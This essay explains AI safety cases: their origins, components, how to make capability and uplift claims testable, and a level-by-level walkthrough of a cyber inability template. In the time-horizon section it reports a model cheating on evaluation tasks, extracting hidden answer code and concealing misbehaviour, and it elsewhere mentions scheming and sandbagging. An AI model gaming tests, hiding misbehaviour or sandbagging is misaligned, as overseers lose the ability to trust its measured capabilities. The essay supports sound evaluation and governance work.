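# Breaking claims about AI capability and harm into parts that can be tested

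## What safety cases are and who now writes them

Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release usually means judging a broad claim such as "this model poses no unacceptable cyber risk". A safety case is an explicit argument for such a claim. The developer states the claim, splits it into narrower ones, gives the evidence for each, and explains why that evidence is enough. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants since the 1960s, and AI developers and government institutes began to adopt the idea seriously in 2024.

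No single test could settle the cyber claim. If the model solves three of forty hacking exercises, the evaluator has learnt only that this model, with the tools it had that week, failed the other thirty-seven. The claim also covers attackers who will spend months building better tools around the model, and targets that look nothing like the exercises. No exercise can determine what counts as "unacceptable" in the claim, because someone first has to say how much harm is too much, and at what probability. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, the risks that matter include a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. Nobody can stage such an incident as a test. OpenAI also treats a one-off measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound on what people may later get out of it. The low score is therefore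 relevant, but getting from it to the claim takes further reasoning, which can be wrong even when the score is accurate.

### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice break into a hospital network". The top-level claim is the broad statement that the whole argument is meant to support, and sub-claims are the narrower statements under it. Evidence is what someone has observed or measured, such as a model solving three of forty exercises. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would have to explain why a model that fails most of the exercises would also fail to help a novice break into the hospital's network. The argument is the easiest part to leave out because a table of scores looks complete without it.

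*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. It identifies four components of a safety case (argument, evidence, objectives and scope) and sketches what each might look like for a general-purpose model.

The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors the traffic and passes suspected violations to a staff member. The scope also allows for a year's improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software people build around a model) and for a certain amount of further training. Once progress uses up that allowance, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one.

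The objective defines "safe enough". Buhl and colleagues set the threshold for unacceptable risk at a probability of one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more. If the developer ran the model for a year without such a disaster, it would learn almost nothing about whether the model met that threshold, because a system a million times more dangerous, with a one-in-ten chance of disaster each year, would also get through the year without one nine times out of ten. No feasible amount of observation can establish a rate that low, so a safety case needs an argument that infers it from things the developer can observe.

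The evidence in the sketch consists of a report on how the developer identified the risks, experts' views on which capabilities would be dangerous, the evaluation results, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much later improvements might add to the model's capabilities. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to, because it stays below each of the experts' red lines. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and say they do not claim such a case would be sound.

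A test report supplies only evidence, so a reader can accept every figure in it and still not know whether to approve the release. A certificate of compliance records that a product meets a standard or that its maker followed a process. A developer might run every test on an official list with the best available techniques and still release a dangerous model, if the people who wrote the list had weaker models in mind. A safety case has to address the outcome, so the developer must also explain why passing those tests means the risk is low. The system is presumed unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe.

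Usually the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The document stays in use afterwards. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of an incident team that finds a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) circulating on social media. The team can check the safety case to see whether its writers had allowed for that kind of attack, and decide whether the existing safeguards are enough.

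### Where the practice comes from

Safety cases began in British nuclear power. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957 led the industry to adopt them in 1965. The change was part of a larger shift in regulation, from checking that operators followed detailed rules to setting goals and having operators show how they met them. The reasoning was that the people who run a fast-changing technology know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules will lag behind it. Other British industries adopted safety cases after disasters. Offshore oil and gas did so after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham rail crash a year later. Aviation and defence use them too. The latest to adopt them is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed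 72 people in 2017.

Safety cases appeal to people who worry about AI because a rule that fits one generation of models may miss what the next can do. But their record is less reassuring than their use in so many industries suggests. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, a review described how a safety case can decay into a bureaucratic paper exercise. Critics also point out that nobody has produced robust evidence that safety cases work as a way of regulating. Habli and colleagues, who advocate safety cases, concede that industries adopt them on face validity, meaning that they look like the right thing to do.

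Safety cases can grow long, so engineers often draw them as diagrams to help reviewers follow the logic. Two notations are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) puts the top-level claim in a box at the top of a chart, with its sub-claims in boxes below. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use it for AI systems, with rectangles for claims and parallelograms for the strategy by which the developer splits one claim into several. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) links every claim to its support through an explicit argument. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found a missing argument in a published template for arguing that a model is incapable of cyberattacks. The template linked the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks directly to evidence. The same omission would be harder to spot in a page of prose.

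Clymer and colleagues published in March 2024, and during that year AISI began a research programme to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any then in existence. It noted that two developers had already written the idea into their plans. Anthropic included "affirmative cases" in its outline of policies for a future, more dangerous tier of models, and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its deployment measures. (A red team is a group whose job is to attack a system or an argument and find its weaknesses.)

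Feakins and colleagues, writing from the older field, argue that AI researchers took the name and basic idea of safety cases but dropped much of the method. In established practice, a safety case starts before the system exists and lasts until it goes out of service. An aircraft engine's safety depends on careful decisions throughout its design as well as on successful test flights. They complain that AI safety cases mostly look at a finished model just before release and report that nobody could find anything wrong with it. This seems a fair description of the early papers, though Clymer and colleagues did say that they were concentrating on deployment and that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions.

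### The reasons a developer can give

What can a developer actually say in defence of a model? Clymer and colleagues sort the possible answers by what they rely on.

The simplest argument, called an inability argument, is that the system could not cause the harm even with no safeguards around it. For example, a red team might design tasks that any serious attacker would have to complete, and the model might fail them even after being trained specifically for those tasks. A developer can instead argue that safeguards prevent the system from causing the harm in the setting where it will run. A model might be able to develop a weapon of mass destruction if it had free use of the internet, for instance, while monitoring systems prevent it from doing so. The developer can also argue that the system can be trusted not to use a harmful capability it has because, say, it has kept to the developer's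 rules across a wide variety of reliable tests. For much more powerful systems, Clymer and colleagues add the option of deferring to AI advisers on whether other AI systems are safe. This depends on the trust argument, because someone must first show that the advisers deserve trust.

The choice of argument determines which tests are worth running. A low score on hacking exercises is central evidence for an inability argument. If the developer is relying on safeguards, that score hardly matters, and the important test is whether determined people can get past the safeguards.

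Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments and move on to the others as models improved. In 2024 AISI wrote that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough for those risks. In cyber security, developers have now had to move on. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI believes that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can therefore no longer argue that Astra lacks dangerous cyber capability, and any case for releasing it has to rest mainly on safeguards. An inability argument can also fail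 before anyone has demonstrated the ability. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold simply because it could not rule out that they had reached it.

### Who writes them at the end of 2026

Most of what developers publish about a model's safety is not a safety case. The most common document is the system card, which developers release with a model to describe the tests they ran and the results. A risk report also gives the developer's judgement of how large a risk is, with some of the reasons. Both usually contain some kind of argument, but the reader has to reconstruct it.

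Suppose a system card reports that a model stayed below its developer's "High" threshold for cyber capability, and the developer then releases it. The conclusion that the release is safe needs another premise, that models below High are safe enough to release in this way. Such thresholds come from a safety framework, a company-wide policy on how to measure and manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Under OpenAI's framework, a system that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, reviews whether they do. Buhl and colleagues insist that a full safety case must justify the framework itself, including why the thresholds sit where they do, as well as show that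 the developer followed it. The clearest difference between a full case and an implicit one is that a full case states the premise that models below the threshold are safe enough to release, so reviewers can challenge it.

Few public documents pass that test. Google DeepMind published one candidate in 2025, on the risk of scheming, in which a model covertly works against the people overseeing it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used it to work through the position of an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write the software for its robots. The company would need a safety case for the underlying model to build one for its own product, but Barrett and colleagues found that developers do not currently make such cases available to customers. They also worry that a good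 safety case may no longer be a sign that its writers understood the system, because AI tools can now generate coherent-looking documents.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases, along with safety reviews at each stage from research to external release. If so, the practice has spread from release decisions back into development, which is roughly what Feakins and colleagues had asked for. However, the announcement gives outsiders no way to judge how good the arguments are. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed that all developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI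 proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

EU law now also encourages developers to justify their claims that a model's risk is acceptable. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with its AI Act, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes each of the Code's measures. Developers of the most capable models who sign the Code commit to setting criteria for acceptable risk, which must include measurable tiers and safety margins that allow for weaknesses in their tests. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and they must submit a Model Report before release. They must also repeat the assessment when the conditions that supported their justification no longer hold. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) considered this standard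 far beyond current industry practice.

The Code covers much of the four components. Its acceptance criteria are an objective, its evaluations are evidence, and its conditions are a scope. Practice can still fall short on the argument. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to satisfy the Code, and commits in it to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification might stop holding. But the framework also describes the decision on whether a model has crossed a threshold as a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. Such a decision may be sound, but a reviewer who doubts it has no particular step to dispute.

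In the United States, the same document serves as OpenAI's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and sets out the company's protocols for assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk. These protocols describe how the company will handle its models in general, so they cannot by themselves be a safety case for any one model. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, combines the European and Californian requirements in one document and keeps a separate place for reports on individual models. California may eventually supply more of the reviewers that safety cases need. In September 2026, OpenAI announced support for four state bills, including SB 813 on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

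The main obstacle, which better rules would not remove, is that nobody yet knows how to write a robust argument that a frontier AI system is safe. Buhl, Hilton and their colleagues at AISI make this point and conclude that full and correct safety cases are not yet possible. Their list of open problems starts with how to specify the top-level claim.

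## What makes a claim about an AI system testable

A claim about an AI system is testable if people can agree, before the test, on a result that would show it to be false. For example, a developer might claim that "the model gives novices no meaningful uplift", where uplift is the improvement that access to an AI system gives a person at a task. Two people could read the results of the same trial and never agree on whether the claim is true, because nobody has said who counts as a novice or how big an improvement has to be before it is meaningful.

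Some vagueness near the top of a safety case is normal. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a way to argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. They start with claims such as "the AI system cannot uplift cyberattackers", which they say nobody can prove directly. They then break these down into claims that a single table of results could refute, such as the claim that the system scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice on a particular set of tasks for finding security flaws.

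### Capability, propensity, harm and risk

To make the claim about novices precise, the developer first has to decide what kind of claim it is. Suppose the novice wants to break into a hospital's network and lock staff out of patient records.

A capability claim concerns what the model can do, such as finding a route from a stolen staff password to the server that holds the records. A propensity claim concerns what the model tends to do, such as whether it helps or refuses when a novice asks for help with an attack. Harm is the damage that follows a successful attack, such as cancelled operations. Risk is the likelihood and size of that damage. A weaker model that helps anyone who asks may add more risk than a highly capable model that refuses nearly every such request.

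OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as having High capability in cyber security, and says the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Both statements could be true. Scores on hacking tests help check the statement about capability, but to check the one about risk, a reader would need to know how well the safeguards withstand attacks and what attackers could do if they got past them.

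How well a propensity claim can be tested also depends on how closely the model is monitored. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on tasks and tended to conceal misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from how visible this was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if a later model appeared to misbehave much less, since that model might have learnt to avoid detection. A low rate of observed misbehaviour can mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour well. Anyone who claims that a model rarely misbehaves should therefore say what monitoring would have caught the misbehaviour.

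### "Can" and "cannot"

One successful attempt proves that a model can break into a certain network. The claim that the model cannot break in covers every attempt anyone might make, including attempts with tools that nobody has built yet, so a failed attempt does not prove it.

AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test so far, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded on all twelve of its attempts. Sol's results were accurate, but they covered only AISI's attempts with that model. AISI says even Astra's successes show only the model's minimum capabilities.

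It is more useful to say how often a model succeeds, and at what cost, than to say only that it can. Astra's first success showed that it could do the task, and the other eleven showed that it could do so reliably, which matters more to a defender. A model that succeeds only once in 200 attempts can also do the task. Astra's median run cost about $168. At that price, 200 attempts would cost roughly $33,600, which is more than most teenagers could afford but perhaps not more than a criminal gang could.

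A single success is enough to show that a model can do a task, provided the success is real. If the model found the answer in a file that the testers forgot to remove, it has not shown that it can do the task.

An evaluator can make the claim that a model "cannot" do a task testable by limiting it, for example, by claiming that with a given set of tools and a given budget, the model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in twenty. A test can refute this claim, but it is weaker than "cannot", so the developer has to justify going from the limited claim to the broader one. A developer that says only that it "cannot rule out" a capability has claimed neither that the model has it nor that the model lacks it.

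### Added risk and absolute risk

"Uplift" is the risk a model adds, so a claim of no uplift can be true however high the existing risk is. Suppose 500 novices try to break into hospitals each year, and 2% of them succeed using search engines and free tools, which makes ten break-ins. With the model, 3% succeed, which makes fifteen. The developer can say that the model raises a novice's chance of success by only one percentage point, and a hospital regulator can say that fifteen break-ins a year are intolerable. Both are right about the numbers. The regulator might have found ten intolerable too, in which case the absolute risk would be unacceptable even if the model added nothing.

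The one-point figure could also understate what the model adds. If the model makes hacking look easy and 1,000 novices try instead of 500, the number of break-ins rises to 30. A trial that measures success rates among recruited participants will miss this increase in attempts.

Comparing an AI system with a baseline is attractive because it avoids having to say how much risk is acceptable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often infer that a system is safe because it is "no worse than baseline", although the baseline is often a human or automated system that nobody formally certified. If each release is compared with the one before, small increases in harm can also add up. Suppose there are ten break-ins a year, and each of five releases raises that number by a tenth. Each release adds less than one and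 a half break-ins a year, but after the fifth there are about sixteen a year.

I think it is easy to slide between the two kinds of claim.

Goemans and colleagues introduce their template as an argument that a system causes no "significant increase in cyber risk", but the top claim in their diagram is that there is no unacceptable cyber risk. These claims differ because the total risk could be unacceptable even if the increase is insignificant. They leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that also depends on the model's benefits.

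### Rewriting the claim about novices

The developer's sentence was "the model gives novices no meaningful uplift". Nearly every word needs work.

A claim about a model needs a version number, because "the model" could mean any of several versions. In the summer of 2026, the claim that OpenAI's models could not get through Zero Energy would have been true of GPT-5.6 Sol but false of GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that builds on another developer's model may not know which version it has, because, as Lee and colleagues note, the supplier can update it without notice.

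A testable claim also needs to list the tools the model can use. When METR (2026) moved its tests to new software in January, it ran OpenAI's o3 model on the same tasks with both setups. It estimated that o3 could complete 94-minute tasks half the time under the old setup and 78-minute tasks under the new one. The margins of error overlapped heavily, but a developer with a limit of 90 minutes could have reported o3 as over or under it, depending on the setup. The claim needs to specify safeguards for the same reason. AISI tested Astra without the guardrails that public versions have, so its result supports the claim that the model can break into the network but doesn't show whether the public product would help a novice do it.

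"Novices" is just as vague, and the developer has to say whom it means. The model may not help a security professional who could break into the hospital anyway, or someone who cannot follow its instructions. It could greatly help a person who writes simple programs but knows nothing about security. If a trial mixes all of these people, its average may hide a large effect on the last group.

To be testable, a claim of "uplift" has to specify a task and a baseline. The choice of tasks can change the result. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable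 Tasks* (2026) reports that models continued to improve on some tasks, but that METR's staff did not judge a single AI-designed evaluation useful. Whether these models are "good at AI research" could therefore depend on which tasks someone has in mind. For the hospital, the task might be to reach the patient records within eight hours, and the baseline might be a search engine and free hacking tools. If the baseline were last year's model instead, the same trial could show no uplift.

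"No meaningful" needs a threshold. Goemans and colleagues set it at the point where the model lets someone perform as well as an attacker of a higher tier, such as a novice working at the level of an apprentice. Suppose 8% of novices and 40% of apprentices reach the records unaided. A model that raised the novices' rate to 35% would stay within that limit, but the 27-point rise would far exceed a limit of ten percentage points. The choice between these thresholds depends on how much harm people are prepared to accept, so it can't be settled by a trial.

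The sentence does not mention a setting or a period. Novices might get through an unmonitored replica network but fail when staff respond to alarms. How people get the model also matters, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot effectively take back an open model once people have downloaded it. If the claim has no end date, a developer could keep citing a trial long after better tools had made it irrelevant. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Astra results by advising organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

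With all of this filled in, the claim might read:

> From January to June 2027, version 3.1 of the model raises the share of novices who reach the patient records within eight hours by no more than ten percentage points. The model is available only through the developer's website, with web search, a command line and the public safeguards switched on. Novices are adults who can write simple programs but have never studied or worked in security. The comparison group is similar people who have a search engine and free hacking tools but no AI model. Everyone works on the same replica of a hospital network, where staff respond to alarms.

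The claim that the model raises novices' success rate by less than ten percentage points is testable because a trial could refute it. In a trial with 100 novices in each group, 8 might succeed without the model and 31 with it. The difference is 23 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) of about 13 to 33. The whole interval is above ten, so this result would refute the claim.

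If only 12 succeed with the model, the difference is 4 points and the interval runs from about −4 to 12. A rise of 11 or 12 points is compatible with the data, so the trial has not shown that the rise is at most ten, even though the uplift is not statistically significant. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 0 to 8, and the claim would have passed. The developer should say in advance whether the claim requires the whole interval to fall below the threshold or only the best estimate.

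The longer claim is also much narrower. An attacker might have three weeks instead of eight hours. Whether success on a replica predicts success against a real hospital is a separate question about the test's validity. The 31 successes would be strong evidence against the developer's original sentence, but a pass would leave much more doubt about whether that sentence is true.

### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

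A claim can contain a term whose meaning is unsettled, even when the evaluators are careful. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for the same quantity.

The quantity was the model's 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, and is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

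METR starts with a collection of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. Then it runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

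To estimate h, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it passes. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this was already difficult with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. In January, METR had only 31 tasks that took people an estimated eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for just 5 of them. A few results on long tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

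Many of GPT-5.6 Sol's results were in doubt because the model cheated. It did so more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

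| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures treats the model as unable to do the task, when it might have done it honestly had it tried. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, and puts the estimate far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considers measurements from its current tasks unreliable. Leaving the runs out left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

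METR was trying to measure a capability, but the score also depended on a propensity, the model's tendency to cheat. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so rewording them could change the score without changing what the model can do. The right way to score cheating depends partly on the claim. Stealing the answer is a failure if the claim is about software engineering, but an evaluator testing a claim about hacking might want to measure exactly that ability to find a hole in the test environment.

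METR could still assess Sol without a precise time horizon. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared that the model was not far beyond its rivals. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

Precision matters much more when a model is close to a threshold. Anthropic set one at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached it. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, as Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential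 RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra saying that the threshold appears to have been crossed already. But METR attributed only about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. If the threshold counts only that part, the best estimate is nearer 1.8 than 2, and someone who accepts all of METR's figures could still say that Anthropic has not crossed it.

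## Splitting a claim into sub-claims

The developer made the claim about novices testable by replacing each vague word with a specific one. That replacement is a step in the argument and needs its own justification.

Engineers who use CAE write out such steps and keep to a few standard kinds. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) derived its set from the structure of real assurance cases, which include safety cases and similar arguments about security and reliability. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) lists five kinds: concretion, substitution, decomposition, calculation and evidence incorporation. Each step usually has a side-claim stating why the step is sound.

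### The five kinds of step

Concretion replaces a vague term with a definite one, as the developer did with "novices" and "meaningful". The side-claim is that the definite version captures what people cared about in the vague one. Someone who objects that real attackers will take three weeks rather than eight hours is disputing this side-claim, and no result from the trial can resolve that objection.

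In a substitution, the developer replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing. The developer can't have 200 novices attack a working hospital, so it tests them on a replica. The side-claim is that the replica resembles the hospital in the ways that matter. If the replica's staff know about the trial and watch their alarms more closely than usual, novices may do better against a real hospital than they did in the trial.

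Decomposition replaces a claim with several claims about its parts. Suppose the developer claims that the model does not help novices get into the network, and splits this claim by route into stolen passwords, software flaws, and staff whom the novice tricks. The side-claim has to establish that the parts cover the whole, which is doubtful here because a novice could also plug a device into a socket in the waiting room. It also has to establish that if the claim holds for each part, it holds for the whole, or, as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, that the claim distributes over the parts. Not every property distributes. If every panel of a car is red, the bodywork is red, but a person who can lift each part of a car still can't lift the whole car.

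A calculation derives one number from others. For example, we can calculate the number of extra break-ins each year from the number of novices and the rise in their success rate. The side-claim is that the formula and its inputs are right, which here includes the assumption that the model does not lead more novices to try.

At the bottom of the argument, evidence incorporation ties a claim directly to an observation. The claim should state only what was observed, as in "31 of the 100 participants with the model reached the patient records". Its side-claim is that the evidence is reliable, for example that the scoring software worked and that the logs belong to version 3.1, not an earlier one. Bloomfield and Rushby separate this "measured claim" from the "useful claim" above it. Going from "31 of 100 participants reached the records" to "the model makes novices dangerous to hospitals" requires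 a substitution, which has its own side-claim.

Ideally, the sub-claims and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above them. Where they only make it likely, Bloomfield and Rushby ask writers to mark the step as inductive and examine it with special care. A decomposition or a calculation can sometimes guarantee the claim, because a reviewer can check the coverage or the arithmetic on paper. Substitutions rarely provide that guarantee, because a replica always differs somewhat from the original.

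### A worked case from electricity supply

Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues (2015), in *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability*, used four of the five steps to argue that Nordic32, a reference power network with 32 substations, stays reliable under cyberattack. "Under cyberattack" was too vague to support, so they first made it concrete by naming specific attacks, then analysed one type, in which the attacker gets in through a substation's firewall. They could not attack a live grid, so they substituted a computer simulation. They then decomposed "reliable" into two properties: every consumer has power at least 99% of the time, and lost power never exceeds 20% of the network's nominal capacity. The evidence came from repeated simulations of ten years of operation.

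They checked whether the claim distributes by applying the 99% figure to each consumer separately, because an average could hide someone who had no electricity at all.

Their most useful discovery came from a side-claim. To justify using a simulation in place of the real network, they had to argue that the two were equivalent, and they split this into claims about the simulation software and about the models of the network, its use and its surroundings. When they looked for evidence that the model of use was realistic, they found that it wrongly gave each load a constant demand for power, whereas real demand rises and falls through the day. Running the simulation more times would not have exposed the error, because every run contained it.

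### The cyber inability template, level by level

Goemans and colleagues build their template mainly from decomposition and substitution. In outline, it looks like this:

```
Deploying the system poses no unacceptable risk
├─ Cyber risk is acceptable
│  ├─ Conventional attacks
│  │  ├─ Risk model: a non-expert attacks infrastructure
│  │  │  ├─ Low score on finding software flaws
│  │  │  │  └─ Results from each evaluation set-up
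│  │  │  └─ Low score on exploiting software flaws
│  │  │     └─ Results from each evaluation set-up
│  │  └─ Other risk models
│  └─ Novel attacks
│     └─ Monitoring, revision plan, emergency plan
├─ Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk is acceptable
└─ Risk of losing control is acceptable
```

The top two levels show where the cyber argument would fit in a full safety case. The sub-claims are that each type of risk is acceptable, and the side-claim is that the list of types is adequate. To support the side-claim, Goemans and colleagues expect developers to use outside assessments and standard hazard analyses, such as failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system can fail and work out the consequences of each. They deliberately put no number on "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test scores to a numerical risk,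 so a number would make the argument look more rigorous than it is.

The template then divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks use techniques people already understand, so evaluators can list them and test for them. For novel attacks, the evidence is three arrangements for the period after release: the developer's monitoring of its own system and the wider threat landscape, a protocol for revising the safety case if something new turns up, and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline. The template assumes, without evidence, that the two categories cover every attack.

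Each conventional risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. The template works through one of them in full, in which a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, finds or exploits software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a person with no technical skills to a well-resourced state. The sub-claim is that the system can't raise the non-expert to the next tier, the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks, so the comparison isolates skill. Published risk modelling and outside reviewers support the choice of risk models, but governments may keep some attack methods secret, so the template suggests working with national cyber authorities.

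No evaluator can attack a real waterworks, so at the next level the developer substitutes two sets of proxy tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Both sets consist of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. These are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or doesn't. The sub-claims are that the system stays below the apprentice's threshold on each set.

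Those thresholds mean little unless we know how apprentices and non-experts score without the system. The best evidence is an experiment in which people from each tier attempt the tasks using only internet search. Expert estimates can supplement it, though both sources are imperfect. Volunteers in a study do not have a criminal's motives, and a developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model is bad at. The template assumes that the proxy is sound if its tasks and thresholds are adequate.

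Evaluators can let a system attempt tasks alone, have a person help when it gets stuck, or give it to human participants and measure how much they improve on the same tasks. The template calls for more than one set-up because each covers a different route to harm. A trial with participants measures what people gain from talking to the model, but someone with technical skills could build an agent around the model that outperforms a participant talking to it. Expert advice supports the choice of set-ups.

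At the last level, the claim is about a score, and the evidence is the score itself, with an independent review to catch errors. A side-claim is that the evaluators drew out the model's full capability. Goemans and colleagues split this into two claims, that the evaluators tried hard enough and that the model did not sandbag, and assume that nothing else could make the score misleadingly low.

### Whether the split is complete

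The template leaves three side-claims as unsupported assumptions: that attacks are either conventional or novel, that only tasks and thresholds matter to a proxy, and that low scores mislead for only two reasons. Each is a claim that a list is complete. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty about completeness as perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

The first of the three looks the safest, but it misses some attacks. The template's glossary defines a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that are currently unknown. An attack that researchers have published but no criminal has yet tried fits neither definition. A developer can close the gap by defining a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional, so that the two categories cover every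 attack.

This repair is easy because the second category includes everything that nobody has thought of, but the developer still has to argue that this category is safe. It can't test a model on unknown methods, so it has to rely on noticing a new kind of attack and stopping it. The developer therefore argues that the model can't help with conventional attacks, but that the developer will catch the harm from novel ones in time, which is not an inability argument. A monitoring team that reviews its findings once a week would be too late to stop an attack that does its damage in an afternoon. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge both this problem and developers' strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market.

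Nothing guarantees that the list of risk models is complete. With seven tiers of attacker and, say, five methods and four types of target, there are 140 combinations, and a developer that examines ten of them needs a reason to ignore the other 130. The template also leaves out some paths to harm, because each of its risk models concerns a person whose skill rises by a tier. A fraudster who goes from sending 200 convincing emails a day to sending 20,000 has not moved up a tier, though there may be a hundred times as many victims. The template doesn't cover a system that attacks on its own either. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues listed both as matters for further research and called autonomous attacks speculative. Given what OpenAI now believes about Astra, a developer could hardly leave out autonomous attacks.

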